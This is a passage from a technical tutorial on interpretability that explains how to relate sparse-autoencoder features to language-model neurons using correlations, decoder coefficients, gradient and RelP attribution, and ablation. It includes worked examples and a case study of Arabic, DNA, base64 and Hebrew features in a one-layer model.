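where m_on and m_off are the neuron's average activations when the feature is on and off. The fraction measures how much more active the neuron is when the feature fires, in units of its own standard deviation. The square root depends only on how often the feature fires. For any one feature it is the same for every neuron, so it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the correlations of rare features small. In the 2% example, the neuron is 7 standard deviations more active when the feature is on, and multiplying by 0.032 brings this down to 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 would mean something much weaker for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, where the difference is only 0.44 standard deviations.

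The mix of text has a large effect on the correlation for the same reason. If half the tokens in the sample activated the feature and half were a random selection of other tokens, the correlation between the same neuron and feature would be 0.98 instead of 0.22. Oversampling text that activates a rare feature saves computation, but the resulting correlations aren't comparable with those from ordinary text.

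People disagree about what counts as a high correlation. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the feature-neuron correlations in Anthropic's later work on Claude 3 Sonnet "remarkably high" and questions Anthropic's claim that there was no strongly correlated neuron.

A baseline can help show whether a correlation is specific to a neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses one to look for neurons that recur in separately trained models, over 5 million tokens. It subtracts the correlation found with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, which carries the same information but whose coordinates are no longer neurons. A neuron counts as universal if the excess is above 0.5. For SAE features, if a feature correlates about as well with the best coordinate of a rotated layer as with the best neuron, there would be little reason to think that the neuron is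 special. However, a fixed cutoff is a poor fit for rare features, because a cutoff of 0.5 would rule out the neuron in the 2% example whatever the baseline.

### Correlation without influence

The equation for r_in also shows how a neuron like C in the first section can correlate with a feature that it doesn't influence. The first term is zero if feature i's decoder coefficient on the neuron is zero, but the other terms can still be large. Suppose feature i responds to phone numbers, and its encoder and decoder weights on a neuron are both zero. A second feature responds to contact details, has a decoder coefficient of 0.5 on that neuron, and has a correlation of 0.9 with feature i. If the standard deviation is 1 for the second feature and 0.6 for the neuron, the correlation between feature i and the neuron is 0.9 · 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75. Setting the neuron to zero would still leave feature i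 unchanged, because feature i's encoder weight on it is zero.

Comparisons between models show most clearly that two features can correlate without either affecting the other. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random seed and found an Arabic feature in it that had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature in the first model. The features belong to separate networks, so neither can affect the other. They correlate because both respond to Arabic text.

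Correlation does not depend on how a neuron is connected to the feature, so it works just as well for SAEs on the residual stream and for transcoders, where it is a direct way to find a neuron that responds to the same text as the feature.

### Rare features and sample size

For a rare feature, the number of times it fires in the sample matters most. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about 40 times in Bricken and colleagues' sample of 40 million tokens, and about 5 times in a sample of 5 million. The estimate of m_on, the neuron's average activation when the feature is on, is based on only those few tokens.

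We can roughly estimate the error in m_on by assuming that the firings are independent and that an unrelated neuron varies as much on these tokens as on any others. With k firings, the error is typically about 1/√k of the neuron's standard deviation, or 0.45 for 5 firings. Among 512 unrelated neurons, the one with the largest positive error would then typically appear about 1.4 standard deviations more active when the feature is on. With 41 firings, this would fall to about 0.5. A neuron with a true difference of 7 would stand out in either sample, but 5 firings are too few to rank neurons with differences of around 1.

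In practice the errors can be worse, because firings are often not independent. If all 41 come from a single document about chess, any neuron that responds to chess will look like a good match, even if the feature responds to something else in the document. The documents are therefore worth counting as well as the firings.

If a feature never fires, its correlation with any neuron is undefined, because its standard deviation is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of the 4,096 features in their dictionary did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups from their wider analysis. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* keeps a count of each feature's firings alongside the running sums, which adds almost no overhead and makes doubtful correlations easy to spot.

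### Reading a feature dashboard

Researchers often see these rankings on a feature dashboard, a page that shows a feature's statistics, the text that activates it and the next tokens it promotes. Bricken and colleagues published an interactive dashboard with their paper. McDougall's open-source library sae_vis (*SAE Visualizer*, 2024) replicates it, and Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) extends sae_vis to produce dashboards on a larger scale. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, say in comments on the *sae vis announcement post* that they use sae_vis. Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, describes most of the site's dashboards as "Anthropic-style".

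Many Neuronpedia pages have two short tables side by side. "Neuron Alignment" has the columns Index, Value and % of L₁. Value appears to be the decoder coefficient, and % of L₁ is its share of the coefficients' summed absolute values. "Correlated Neurons" has the columns Index, P. Corr. (Pearson correlation) and Cos Sim. (cosine similarity). Neuronpedia's page for a feature from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of open SAEs, doesn't have these tables and starts with the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens.

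The two tables often disagree, as in these four examples.

| Model | What the SAE reads | Largest values | Most correlated | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | MLP output, block 0 | 376, 507, 72 | 347, 72, 507 | 72, 507 |
| Pythia-70M | Residual stream, block 2 | 156, 397, 64 | 38, 369, 321 | none |
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream, block 8 | 711, 136, 697 | 288, 711, 461 | 711 |
| Gemma 2B | Residual stream, block 10 | 50, 752, 687 | 687, 752, 161 | 752, 687 |

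Despite the tables' titles, these numbers all refer to coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, not to neurons in the usual sense. The first page is especially easy to misread because Neuronpedia lists the SAE under "MLP Post", although it reads the MLP output according to the configuration on the same page.

The correlations on these four pages also appear to be wrong. On each page, the P. Corr. column repeats the figures from the Value column in the same order, even where the coordinates differ. For the Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists a value of 0.30 for coordinate 50 and a correlation of 0.30 for coordinate 687. The next two figures in both columns, 0.12 and 0.11, also match.

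The figures for the first Pythia feature are implausible. The feature fires on 0.009% of tokens, or roughly 380 times in the 4.2 million tokens behind the dashboard. For a coordinate to have a correlation of 0.17 with such a rare feature, it would have to be about 18 standard deviations from its average when the feature fires. The most likely explanation is a display error, in which case the list of coordinates may still be right.

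All twelve values in the alignment table are positive. If the table ranked coefficients by absolute value and their signs were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The table therefore probably ranks them by signed value, which would leave out large negative coefficients like those of the Arabic feature.

The Cos Sim. column is presumably the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations:

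cos = Σ_t f_t a_t / √( Σ_t f_t² · Σ_t a_t² )

Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without subtracting the averages. The two measures give similar values for units that are nearly always at zero. The neuron in the 2% example has a cosine of 0.224 and a correlation of 0.221. For units with a high average, they can differ widely. If a feature is on for half of all tokens and an unrelated neuron stays close to 1, their cosine is about 0.71 while their correlation is about 0. If a neuron is at 1 except when the feature fires, and then drops to 0, the correlation is −1 and the cosine is 0. A high cosine with a low correlation therefore suggests a shared background level of activity, while a strongly negative correlation with a cosine near zero suggests the neuron switches off when the feature switches on.

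A neuron with a large decoder coefficient may be missing from the correlation list because it varies a lot on text unrelated to the feature. Coordinate 50 of the Gemma feature could be an example. Its coefficient is 2.5 times the next largest, but it is not among the three most correlated coordinates. Such a neuron may still matter a great deal on tokens where the feature fires, like neuron B in the first section.

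A neuron can rank high by correlation but have a small coefficient, as coordinate 288 may on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 page. Its standard deviation is worth checking first. If the neuron has a small scale, dividing its coefficient by its standard deviation will move it up the ranking by coefficient. If it doesn't move up, the correlation probably comes from other features that fire at the same time, one of which may have a large coefficient on the neuron. Version 0.2.9 of McDougall's library added a table of correlations between features, which helps to find them.

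Sometimes the lists have nothing in common, as on Neuronpedia's page for the second Pythia feature. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature is a milder example from actual neurons. Neuron 67 has the highest correlation with the feature, while neuron 227 has the highest coefficient. Even a neuron at the top of both lists doesn't necessarily make the feature fire, because neither list includes the neuron's encoder weight.

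## Measuring what each neuron contributes on a given input

If an SAE reads neuron activations, we can calculate exactly how much each neuron contributes to a feature on a given token. Let e_n be the feature's encoder weight on neuron n and a_n the neuron's activation. If we collect the SAE's biases into a constant β, the pre-activation is

p = β + Σ_n e_n a_n, with β = b_e − Σ_n e_n b_d,n

where b_d,n is the neuron's entry in b_d. The term e_n a_n is the neuron's contribution. Here is an example with β = −1.0 and four neurons.

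| Neuron | Encoder weight | Activation | Contribution | Feature with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 2.1, so the feature's activation is 1.1. Neuron B has the largest weight and D is the most active, but A contributes the most.

Without A, the pre-activation would be −0.4. The feature's activation can't fall below zero, so removing A lowers it by only 1.1, although A contributes 1.5. Removing D lowers it by 0.8. The two drops add up to 1.9, which is more than the feature's full activation of 1.1. Contributions to the pre-activation don't have this problem, so they are a better basis for ranking neurons.

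In a TopK SAE, the contributions explain why a feature's pre-activation is high but not why the feature is among the K largest. To explain its selection, we can compare feature i with feature j, the strongest feature that was not selected. The difference between their pre-activations also splits into one term per neuron, (e_in − e_jn) a_n. A neuron with the same encoder weight in both features may contribute a lot to each, but it does not affect which one ranks higher.

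### Choosing a baseline

The contributions above compare each neuron with an activation of zero. We can use any other baseline r_n instead, and the split is still exact:

p = p(r) + Σ_n e_n (a_n − r_n)

Here p(r) is the pre-activation with every neuron at its baseline. Suppose the average activations of the four neurons are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 3.5. With these as the baseline, p(r) is −0.42 and the contributions are as follows.

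| Neuron | Contribution relative to zero | Contribution relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Neuron D's contribution falls from second largest to smallest. The neuron is nearly always active, so it supplies much of the pre-activation on this token but does little to explain why the feature fires here and not elsewhere. Arora and colleagues, who used a zero baseline for their case studies in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the results for every dataset.

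An average baseline can also reveal neurons that matter because they are inactive. If a neuron has an encoder weight of −0.5, an average activation of 2 and an activation of 0 on this token, its contribution is 0 with a zero baseline and +1 with an average baseline. The feature fires partly because this neuron, which usually suppresses it, is inactive.

A third option is to take the baseline from a similar text on which the feature doesn't fire. For the Arabic feature, this could be the same sentence in Hebrew. The contributions then account for the difference between the two texts, and anything the texts share cancels out.

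### The direct path to other SAEs

For an SAE on the MLP layer's output, the contribution is a_n (w_n · e), where a_n is the neuron's activation and the dot product of its output vector w_n and the feature's encoder vector e replaces the encoder weight. For example, a neuron with output vector (2, −1) and activation 3 contributes 3 · 0.4 = 1.2 to a feature with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8).

For an SAE on the residual stream, the sum also includes the token embedding x_0, the attention outputs h_l and the neurons of all blocks so far:

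p = constant + e · x_0 + Σ_l e · h_l + Σ_l Σ_n a_n,l (w_n,l · e)

For an SAE placed after the first 20 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, the last sum has 286,720 terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, raises the possibility that a residual-stream feature merely reflects a single neuron in an earlier layer. If so, we would expect one of these terms to account for most of the variation in p.

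These terms add up exactly to the pre-activation, but they can badly understate the influence of early neurons. Suppose a neuron in block 3 adds 0.2 directly to a feature after block 20. It also supplies most of the input to a neuron in block 10, which adds 1.5. The formula counts only 0.2 for the block 3 neuron, although the block 10 neuron would hardly be active without it.

The direct path also covers only one token position. If a neuron is active on the word "Cairo" and an attention head copies the neuron's output to a later token, the formula includes the neuron's effect on a feature at that token as part of the attention output.

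### Gradients and integrated gradients

Ablation also captures indirect effects, but it takes a separate forward pass for each neuron, which means nearly 460,000 passes for one token position in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gradient attribution estimates all these effects with one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute derivatives. Each neuron's score is

(a_n − r_n) · ∂p/∂a_n

The derivative is the change in p per unit of a very small change in a_n, through every path between them. For the direct path alone, the derivative is w_n · e, and the score equals the exact contribution given above. Over longer paths, the score is an approximation because it assumes the derivative stays the same all the way to the baseline.

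Suppose an early neuron X adds 3 to the input of a later ReLU neuron and an early neuron Y subtracts 2. The later neuron then has an activation of 1 and adds 1 to p. The derivative of p with respect to the later neuron's input is 1, so with a zero baseline X gets a score of 3. Removing X turns the later neuron off, which lowers p by only 1. If Y subtracted 4 instead, the later neuron would be off and X and Y would both get a score of zero, even though removing Y would turn it on.

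Integrated gradients averages the derivative over several points between the baseline and the actual activation:

(a_n − r_n) · (1/K) Σ_k ∂p/∂a_n, taken at r_n + (k/K)(a_n − r_n) for k = 1 to K

As X's input to the later neuron rises from 0 to 3, the derivative is 0 until the input reaches 2, and 1 after that. Its average over the whole path is 1/3, which gives X the correct score of 1. With K = 10, four of the ten points lie above 2, so the score is 1.2.

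If only one neuron moves along the path, this method needs K backward passes per neuron and is slower than ablation. It saves time only when many neurons move together, but moving them together changes the result.

| Method | Neuron X | Neuron Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero, one neuron at a time | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 1 | −2 | −1 |
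| Integrated gradients, both together | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The later neuron adds 1 to p, and the scores of 3 and −2 divide that contribution between the two early neurons. The ablation figures measure how much p depends on each early neuron while the other stays unchanged. No method can do both here, because the ReLU makes the effect of one early neuron depend on the other.

Arora and colleagues describe several versions of integrated gradients for internal activations. Some move the model's input from the baseline to the actual text, which changes the neurons' activations as a result, while others move the activations directly. Scores from different versions aren't interchangeable.

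### Where normalisation breaks the sum

Most language models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each coordinate x_i by the root mean square of the whole vector, √(ε + mean(x²)), and then multiplies the result by a learned factor. Here ε is a tiny constant. The denominator depends on every coordinate, so a neuron can change a feature without writing anything in the direction that the encoder reads.

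Suppose neuron 1 writes (3, 0), neuron 2 writes (0, 4), and a feature's pre-activation is the first coordinate of their normalised sum, ignoring the learned factors. The sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the pre-activation is 0.85. Without neuron 2, the root mean square would be 2.12 and the pre-activation would rise to 1.41.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator held fixed | 0.85 | 0 |
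| Ablation to zero | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.54 | −0.54 |

If we hold the denominator fixed, the contributions add up to the pre-activation, but neuron 2's score of zero misses its effect on the denominator. The gradient scores include this effect but add up to zero. They always do in such a case, because doubling the whole vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The example exaggerates the problem for single neurons, since one neuron among thousands usually barely changes the vector's length.

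In most models, normalisation affects only the indirect paths to an SAE that reads the raw residual stream, so the direct contributions stay exact. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP output, which puts a denominator in the direct path too. The direct path to a transcoder that reads the normalised input of an MLP layer also has a denominator.

### RelP

*RelP* (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) deals with these nonlinearities by running the model normally, then taking the gradient of a simplified copy in which some quantities keep the values they had on this input. For a model like Llama 3, it uses the following rules.

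| Operation | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x_i / √(ε + mean(x²)) | the denominator |
| SiLU, the function σ in SwiGLU | g · s(g), where s(g) lies between 0 and 1 | s(g) |
| Attention | Σ_k A_k v_k, a weighted sum over earlier tokens | the weights A_k |

This leaves one nonlinear operation, the multiplication of gate and up values in the MLP layer. If a neuron supplies the whole gate value of 2 and the whole up value of 3, their product is 6. Gradient times activation gives the neuron 6 through each value, or 12 in total, twice the correct amount. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. In a model without bias terms, the scores then add up to the target at each layer, provided they include the parts of the residual stream that bypass the layer.

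The neuron in block 3 from the earlier example shows how these scores differ from ablation. Suppose it supplies 60% of both the gate value and the up value of the neuron in block 10, which adds 1.5 to the feature. RelP gives the block 3 neuron 60% of 1.5, or 0.9, plus its direct contribution of 0.2, for a total of 1.1. If we remove the block 3 neuron, the gate and up values both fall to 40% of their original values. For large gate values, their product falls to about 16% of its original value, so the feature loses about 1.26 through the block 10 neuron and about 1.46 in total.

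Holding the attention weights constant also has a drawback, which is that a neuron gets a score of zero if it affects a feature only by changing which tokens an attention head attends to.

There is strong evidence that RelP improves on plain gradients for whole MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to predict who receives an object, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They replaced a layer's output with its output on a prompt that swaps the two names, and compared the actual change in the model's preference with each method's estimate. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the actual changes had a correlation of 0.956 with RelP's estimates and 0.006 with those from plain gradients. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. The researchers added up the scores over all coordinates of each output, so the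 test doesn't show how accurate the scores of individual neurons are.

RelP isn't always better. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a public benchmark for finding which connections between attention heads and MLP blocks produce a behaviour. In Llama 3.1, RelP's average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as a plain gradient method's, while two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

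### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these scores on individual neurons in their work on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, mentioned in the first section. They used four kinds of sentence openings, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Each opening has a counterpart with the subject switched between singular and plural. The target is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form.

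For each kind of sentence, they averaged every neuron's score over 300 pairs and kept the k neurons with the highest scores. They treated the same neuron at two token positions as two units. On 40 other pairs, they then set all the remaining units to their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the target in the full model, m(C) is the target with only the chosen set C intact, and m(∅) is the target with every unit at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the set reproduces the full model's preference. Their second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after averaging out the chosen set and leaving everything else intact. It should be close to 0, because otherwise other units can also do the job.

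The hundredfold advantage of neurons over MLP output coordinates came from experiments with integrated gradients, in which SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons. RelP closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the method needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. The required sets of neurons were also much smaller than the required sets of MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

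It took fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates to reach the same total effect, partly because the neurons had more extreme scores. The top neurons were also spread over many layers, whereas the top MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

Neurons did much worse in earlier work. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's behaviour on a similar task, while about 100 SAE features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used MLP output coordinates as their "neurons". That may explain much of the gap between the earlier and later results, although the models also differ.

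Some of the high-scoring neurons are obviously related to verb agreement. For openings like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron on the subject is neuron 12056 in layer 19, whose activation is negative on English plural subjects such as "they". Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is next, and its activation is positive on plural nouns in several languages. On the last word before the verb, the top neurons are mostly in very late layers. Many of the automatic descriptions of the other high-scoring neurons are hard to relate to verb agreement.

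The figure of 200 neurons applies to a narrow task. If the averages come from sentences with the same structure, setting a neuron to its average removes the difference between singular and plural but preserves what those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons then only have to encode whether the subject is singular or plural, while the rest of the model can still supply the information that a verb comes next.

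Without paired sentences, Arora and colleagues had to use a zero baseline for the scores. They still needed fewer units when they used neurons than when they used the model's other activations, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Both results held whether they set the remaining units to their averages or to zero.

They also checked whether neurons with high scores can change an answer. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the target, which was the sum of the five highest next-token scores. They picked out 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer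 from the capital to the state.

### Using a feature as the target

In all these experiments the target is the model's output. To find the neurons behind an SAE feature, we can use the feature's pre-activation p instead. For a residual-stream SAE, the gradient of p with respect to the stream at the chosen token is the encoder vector e. The backward pass therefore starts from e at that token and runs back through the simplified copy of the model. With a zero baseline, a neuron's score is

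a_n · ∂p/∂a_n

where RelP supplies the derivative. If we block every path through later attention and MLP layers, the derivative is w_n · e and we are back at the direct contribution.

The pre-activation p is a better target than the feature's activation because the activation's gradient is zero whenever the feature is off. With p as the target, we can also ask which neurons keep a feature from firing.

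Arora and colleagues use the same formula with another neuron's activation in place of p to measure the connections between neurons. They tested it on the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for verb agreement by removing the weakest connections. Blocking paths through the MLP layers in between worked best and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. An SAE feature is a reasonable substitute for the second neuron because its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the residual stream.

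This is a derivation, and the closest published work appears to trace features back to the model's input, not to its neurons. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) takes an SAE feature's activation as the target and scores each image patch. In one example, a feature labelled "Despair" is most active on a patch of background floor, but the scores point to spilled pills elsewhere. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) passes scores from SAE features back through the encoder to the input tokens. Both use gradients or similar methods that pass through the model's neurons, so reading off neuron scores there should not be difficult.

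### Checking the list by ablation

Ablation tests the scores for features further from the neurons, but for an SAE on neuron activations it can only confirm the arithmetic. To run the test, we can keep the top neurons, set all others to their averages and calculate faithfulness with p as the target.

In the example with neurons A to D, p is 1.1 normally and −0.42 with every neuron at its average. Keeping only A gives a p of 0.98 and a faithfulness of 0.92. Keeping A and B gives a p of 1.30 and a faithfulness of 1.13. This faithfulness exceeds 1 because neuron C, which holds the feature back on this token, has been lowered to its average. A faithfulness above 1 therefore means the list leaves out neurons with negative contributions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka attribution* that such values can hide poor results elsewhere when faithfulness is averaged over sets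 of different sizes.

Zero and mean ablation can give different results. Setting neuron D to zero moves it far from its usual 3.5, which may affect later layers in ways that have little to do with the feature. Setting D to its average avoids this problem but leaves its usual support for the feature in place. A neuron that matters only under zero ablation is probably part of the constant background.

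It also helps to compare the results with those from removing random neurons, because removing thousands of neurons may damage any computation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the neurons that were in the top 10% for at least half of a task's examples. For most of the six tasks, removing these neurons lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size.

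However, the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's list. Each list had more than 20,000 neurons, so many of the lower entries may be noise. Even so, a list for one Arabic token may be a poor guide to which neurons drive the feature on Arabic text in general. Averaging scores over many tokens would give a more stable list.

The neurons identified also depend on the method. Li and Subramani used RelP and a version of integrated gradients to find neurons for the same task, and the two sets had an overlap of 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). Random sets of this size would have an overlap below 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but each set contains many neurons that the other lacks.

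Searching directly for a good set of units avoids having to choose between gradient methods. *Matryoshka attribution* trains one score per unit. At each step it picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k units with the highest scores, mostly replaces the others with their activations on a counterfactual text, and adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original. Averaged over all set sizes, it was more faithful than the gradient methods it was compared with, including for individual neurons. For small sets, integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better. Matryoshka attribution needs thousands of training steps and gives one ranking for a whole dataset, so it would suit a feature's typical behaviour better than its activation on a single token.

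## Four features of a one-layer model and their neurons

Bricken and colleagues used simpler tools than these to look for the neurons behind four features of their one-layer model: decoder coefficients, correlations and a lot of reading. The four features respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 text and Hebrew script, and all come from the dictionary with 4,096 features. For each one, the team wanted to know whether the SAE had found something new or had only returned a neuron that was already easy to describe.

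A one-layer model makes this easier to settle. Its MLP is the last layer before the output, so a neuron's or feature's effect on the next-token scores is nearly linear, and one can calculate it from the weights.

### Confirming what the features respond to

Comparing a feature with neurons is only informative if we know what the feature responds to. The team needed a way to label millions of tokens automatically, so they wrote a formula for each kind of text, which they call a proxy:

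log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string s in ordinary text, calculated as the product of its tokens' frequencies. P(s | context) is its probability under a simple model of the context. The DNA model gives A, C, G and T a probability of ¼ each, so a particular six-letter string has a probability of about 1 in 4,000. If that string consists of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, P(s) is 1 in 10 billion and the score is about 14.7. The base64 model treats the 64 permitted characters as equally likely. The Arabic and Hebrew proxies depend mostly on whether the characters belong to the blocks that Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, reserves for those scripts.

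The proxies misclassify some tokens, such as spaces and punctuation inside Arabic text. When the Arabic feature is barely active, its proxy classifies only 25% of the tokens as Arabic. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), gives three possible reasons: the proxy may be wrong, the language model may be uncertain about the kind of text, or the dictionary may be too small, so that features it lacks show up as weak activity in the features it has.

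The team also checked that the features affect the model's predictions. Subtracting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic text. The SAE is trained only on the neurons' activations, so these effects on the model's predictions are independent evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the data.

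### The Arabic feature and neuron 489

Bricken and colleagues looked for an Arabic neuron by searching each neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script. They found only one Arabic example, and that neuron's other 19 examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so a random selection of 10,240 examples (20 for each of the 512 neurons) would include about 13 in Arabic. Arabic text therefore produces a neuron's highest activations less often than chance would predict.

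However, a neuron could fire at half strength on every Arabic token and still have no Arabic in its top 20 examples. Top examples can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. The team notes that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing until one looks at their weaker activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem for features, using a Golden Gate Bridge feature as its example.

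The decoder vector has 27 sizeable coefficients, so it doesn't look like a copy of one neuron either. To rule out the possibility that the feature was a sharpened version of a single neuron, the team relied on correlation, which they trusted more than coefficients. Their sample of about 41 million tokens was large enough for this. If it had the same share of Arabic as the training data, it contained more than 50,000 Arabic tokens.

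The best match was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team plotted the full distribution of activations for both the neuron and the feature, colouring each part by the proxy score. The feature's strong activations are nearly all Arabic, but Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the neuron's distribution. The feature is therefore not just neuron 489 with its weak activations removed, because that would require Arabic to dominate the neuron's strong activations.

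The team then compared how features and neurons affect output tokens. To calculate a feature's effects, they multiplied its decoder vector by the down-projection and by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, approximating the normalisation in between. For neurons, they did the same calculation starting from the neuron's output vector. Because every step is linear, a feature's effect on a token is the sum of the neurons' effects, each multiplied by the feature's decoder coefficient for that neuron. A feature can therefore promote Arabic even when none of its neurons does so specifically.

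| | Decoder coefficient | Effect on Arabic tokens | Effect on Russian tokens | Effect on Korean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron J | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron K | −0.7 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature | | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron J promotes Russian and Korean more than Arabic, but the feature promotes only Arabic because the negative coefficient on neuron K cancels J's effect on the other two languages. The real Arabic feature's three largest coefficients are negative, so some of its neurons may similarly cancel effects on other languages.

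Neuron 489 resembles neuron J. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. Its effects on Arabic tokens are slightly positive overall, though some are negative. The feature has much larger positive effects on Arabic tokens than on the rest of the vocabulary, and these tokens form a separate group.

Finally, the team drew two scatter plots of the feature against neuron 489. One compares their activations on each token of text, and the other compares their effects on the score of each token in the vocabulary. A scatter plot can reveal a relationship that a correlation would understate. For example, if the feature stayed off until the neuron passed some threshold and then rose with it, the points would form a bent line. Here both the plots and the correlations showed only minimal similarity between the feature and the neuron. In the plot of effects, the Arabic tokens are cleanly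 separated from the others along the feature's axis but not along the neuron's.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Arabic is an awkward test case because the dictionary splits it among several features. Feature 3450 does not fire on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the") in any of the five random examples containing it, and another Arabic feature, 3134, fires there instead. When a character is split into two tokens, feature 3450 usually fires only on the second, and feature 3399 fires on the first. A neuron that responded to all Arabic text would therefore match each of these features imperfectly.

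DNA doesn't have this problem, because feature 2937 is the only DNA feature. It often identifies DNA better than the proxy does. It fires on "TGG AGT", which the proxy excludes because of the space, and on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where a DNA sequence is about to begin. It may miss the first few tokens of a sequence.

Even so, neither ranking produced a DNA neuron. DNA makes up a tiny fraction of the text that activates neuron 67, which has the highest correlation with the feature. Neuron 227, which has the highest coefficient, has no DNA in its top examples.

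Neuron 470 responds notably to base64 strings, such as the letters and digits at the end of a YouTube link, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Its correlation with the base64 feature, 2357, is 0.18. It raises the scores of base64 tokens somewhat and those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. The team concluded that the neuron probably helps represent base64 but mostly does other things.

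The low correlation is compatible with that. If the neuron and the feature were each simply on or off, a correlation of 0.18 could mean that neuron 470 fires whenever the feature does, but that the feature is active on only about 3% of the tokens where the neuron fires.

The size of the dictionary may also lower this correlation. A smaller dictionary with 512 features has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features. Feature 2357 fires more on letters, another fires more on digits, and the third fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Even a perfect base64 neuron would therefore not match feature 2357 exactly. Comparing neuron 470 with the single feature in the smaller dictionary would be a better test of whether the model has a base64 neuron.

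A model can have a neuron for base64. The same group had earlier found one in models with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons respond to fewer kinds of text.

The Hebrew feature (416) has the weakest match. Its most correlated neuron is again neuron 489, with a correlation of only 0.1. The team searched the top examples of every neuron for characters from the main Hebrew Unicode block and found none. Bricken uses Hebrew as his example of a feature that is "effectively invisible" in the neurons. The phrase fits base64 less well, since someone studying neuron 470 would have noticed base64 strings among the text that activates it.

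### The same features in a second model

Bricken and colleagues also looked for all four features in their second model, which differs from the first only in its random seed. For each one, they picked the feature in that model's dictionary that had the highest correlation with it. The table also gives each feature's correlation with its proxy.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Most correlated neuron in the same model | Correlation with the best feature in the second model |
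|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.74 | 489 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 67 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 470 (0.18) | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 489 (0.10) | 0.92 |

The square of the correlation between two units is the share of one unit's variance that a straight-line fit can predict from the other. Neuron 470 predicts about 3% of the variance of the base64 feature, even though the feature is computed partly from that neuron's activity, while the matching feature in a separate network predicts about 72%.

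The contrast is real, but the comparison is somewhat biased against the neurons, because both SAEs were trained with a penalty that favours rarely active features and the neurons were not. In random text from the team's automated tests, the average neuron was at zero only 54% of the time, which tends to keep its correlation with a rare feature low.

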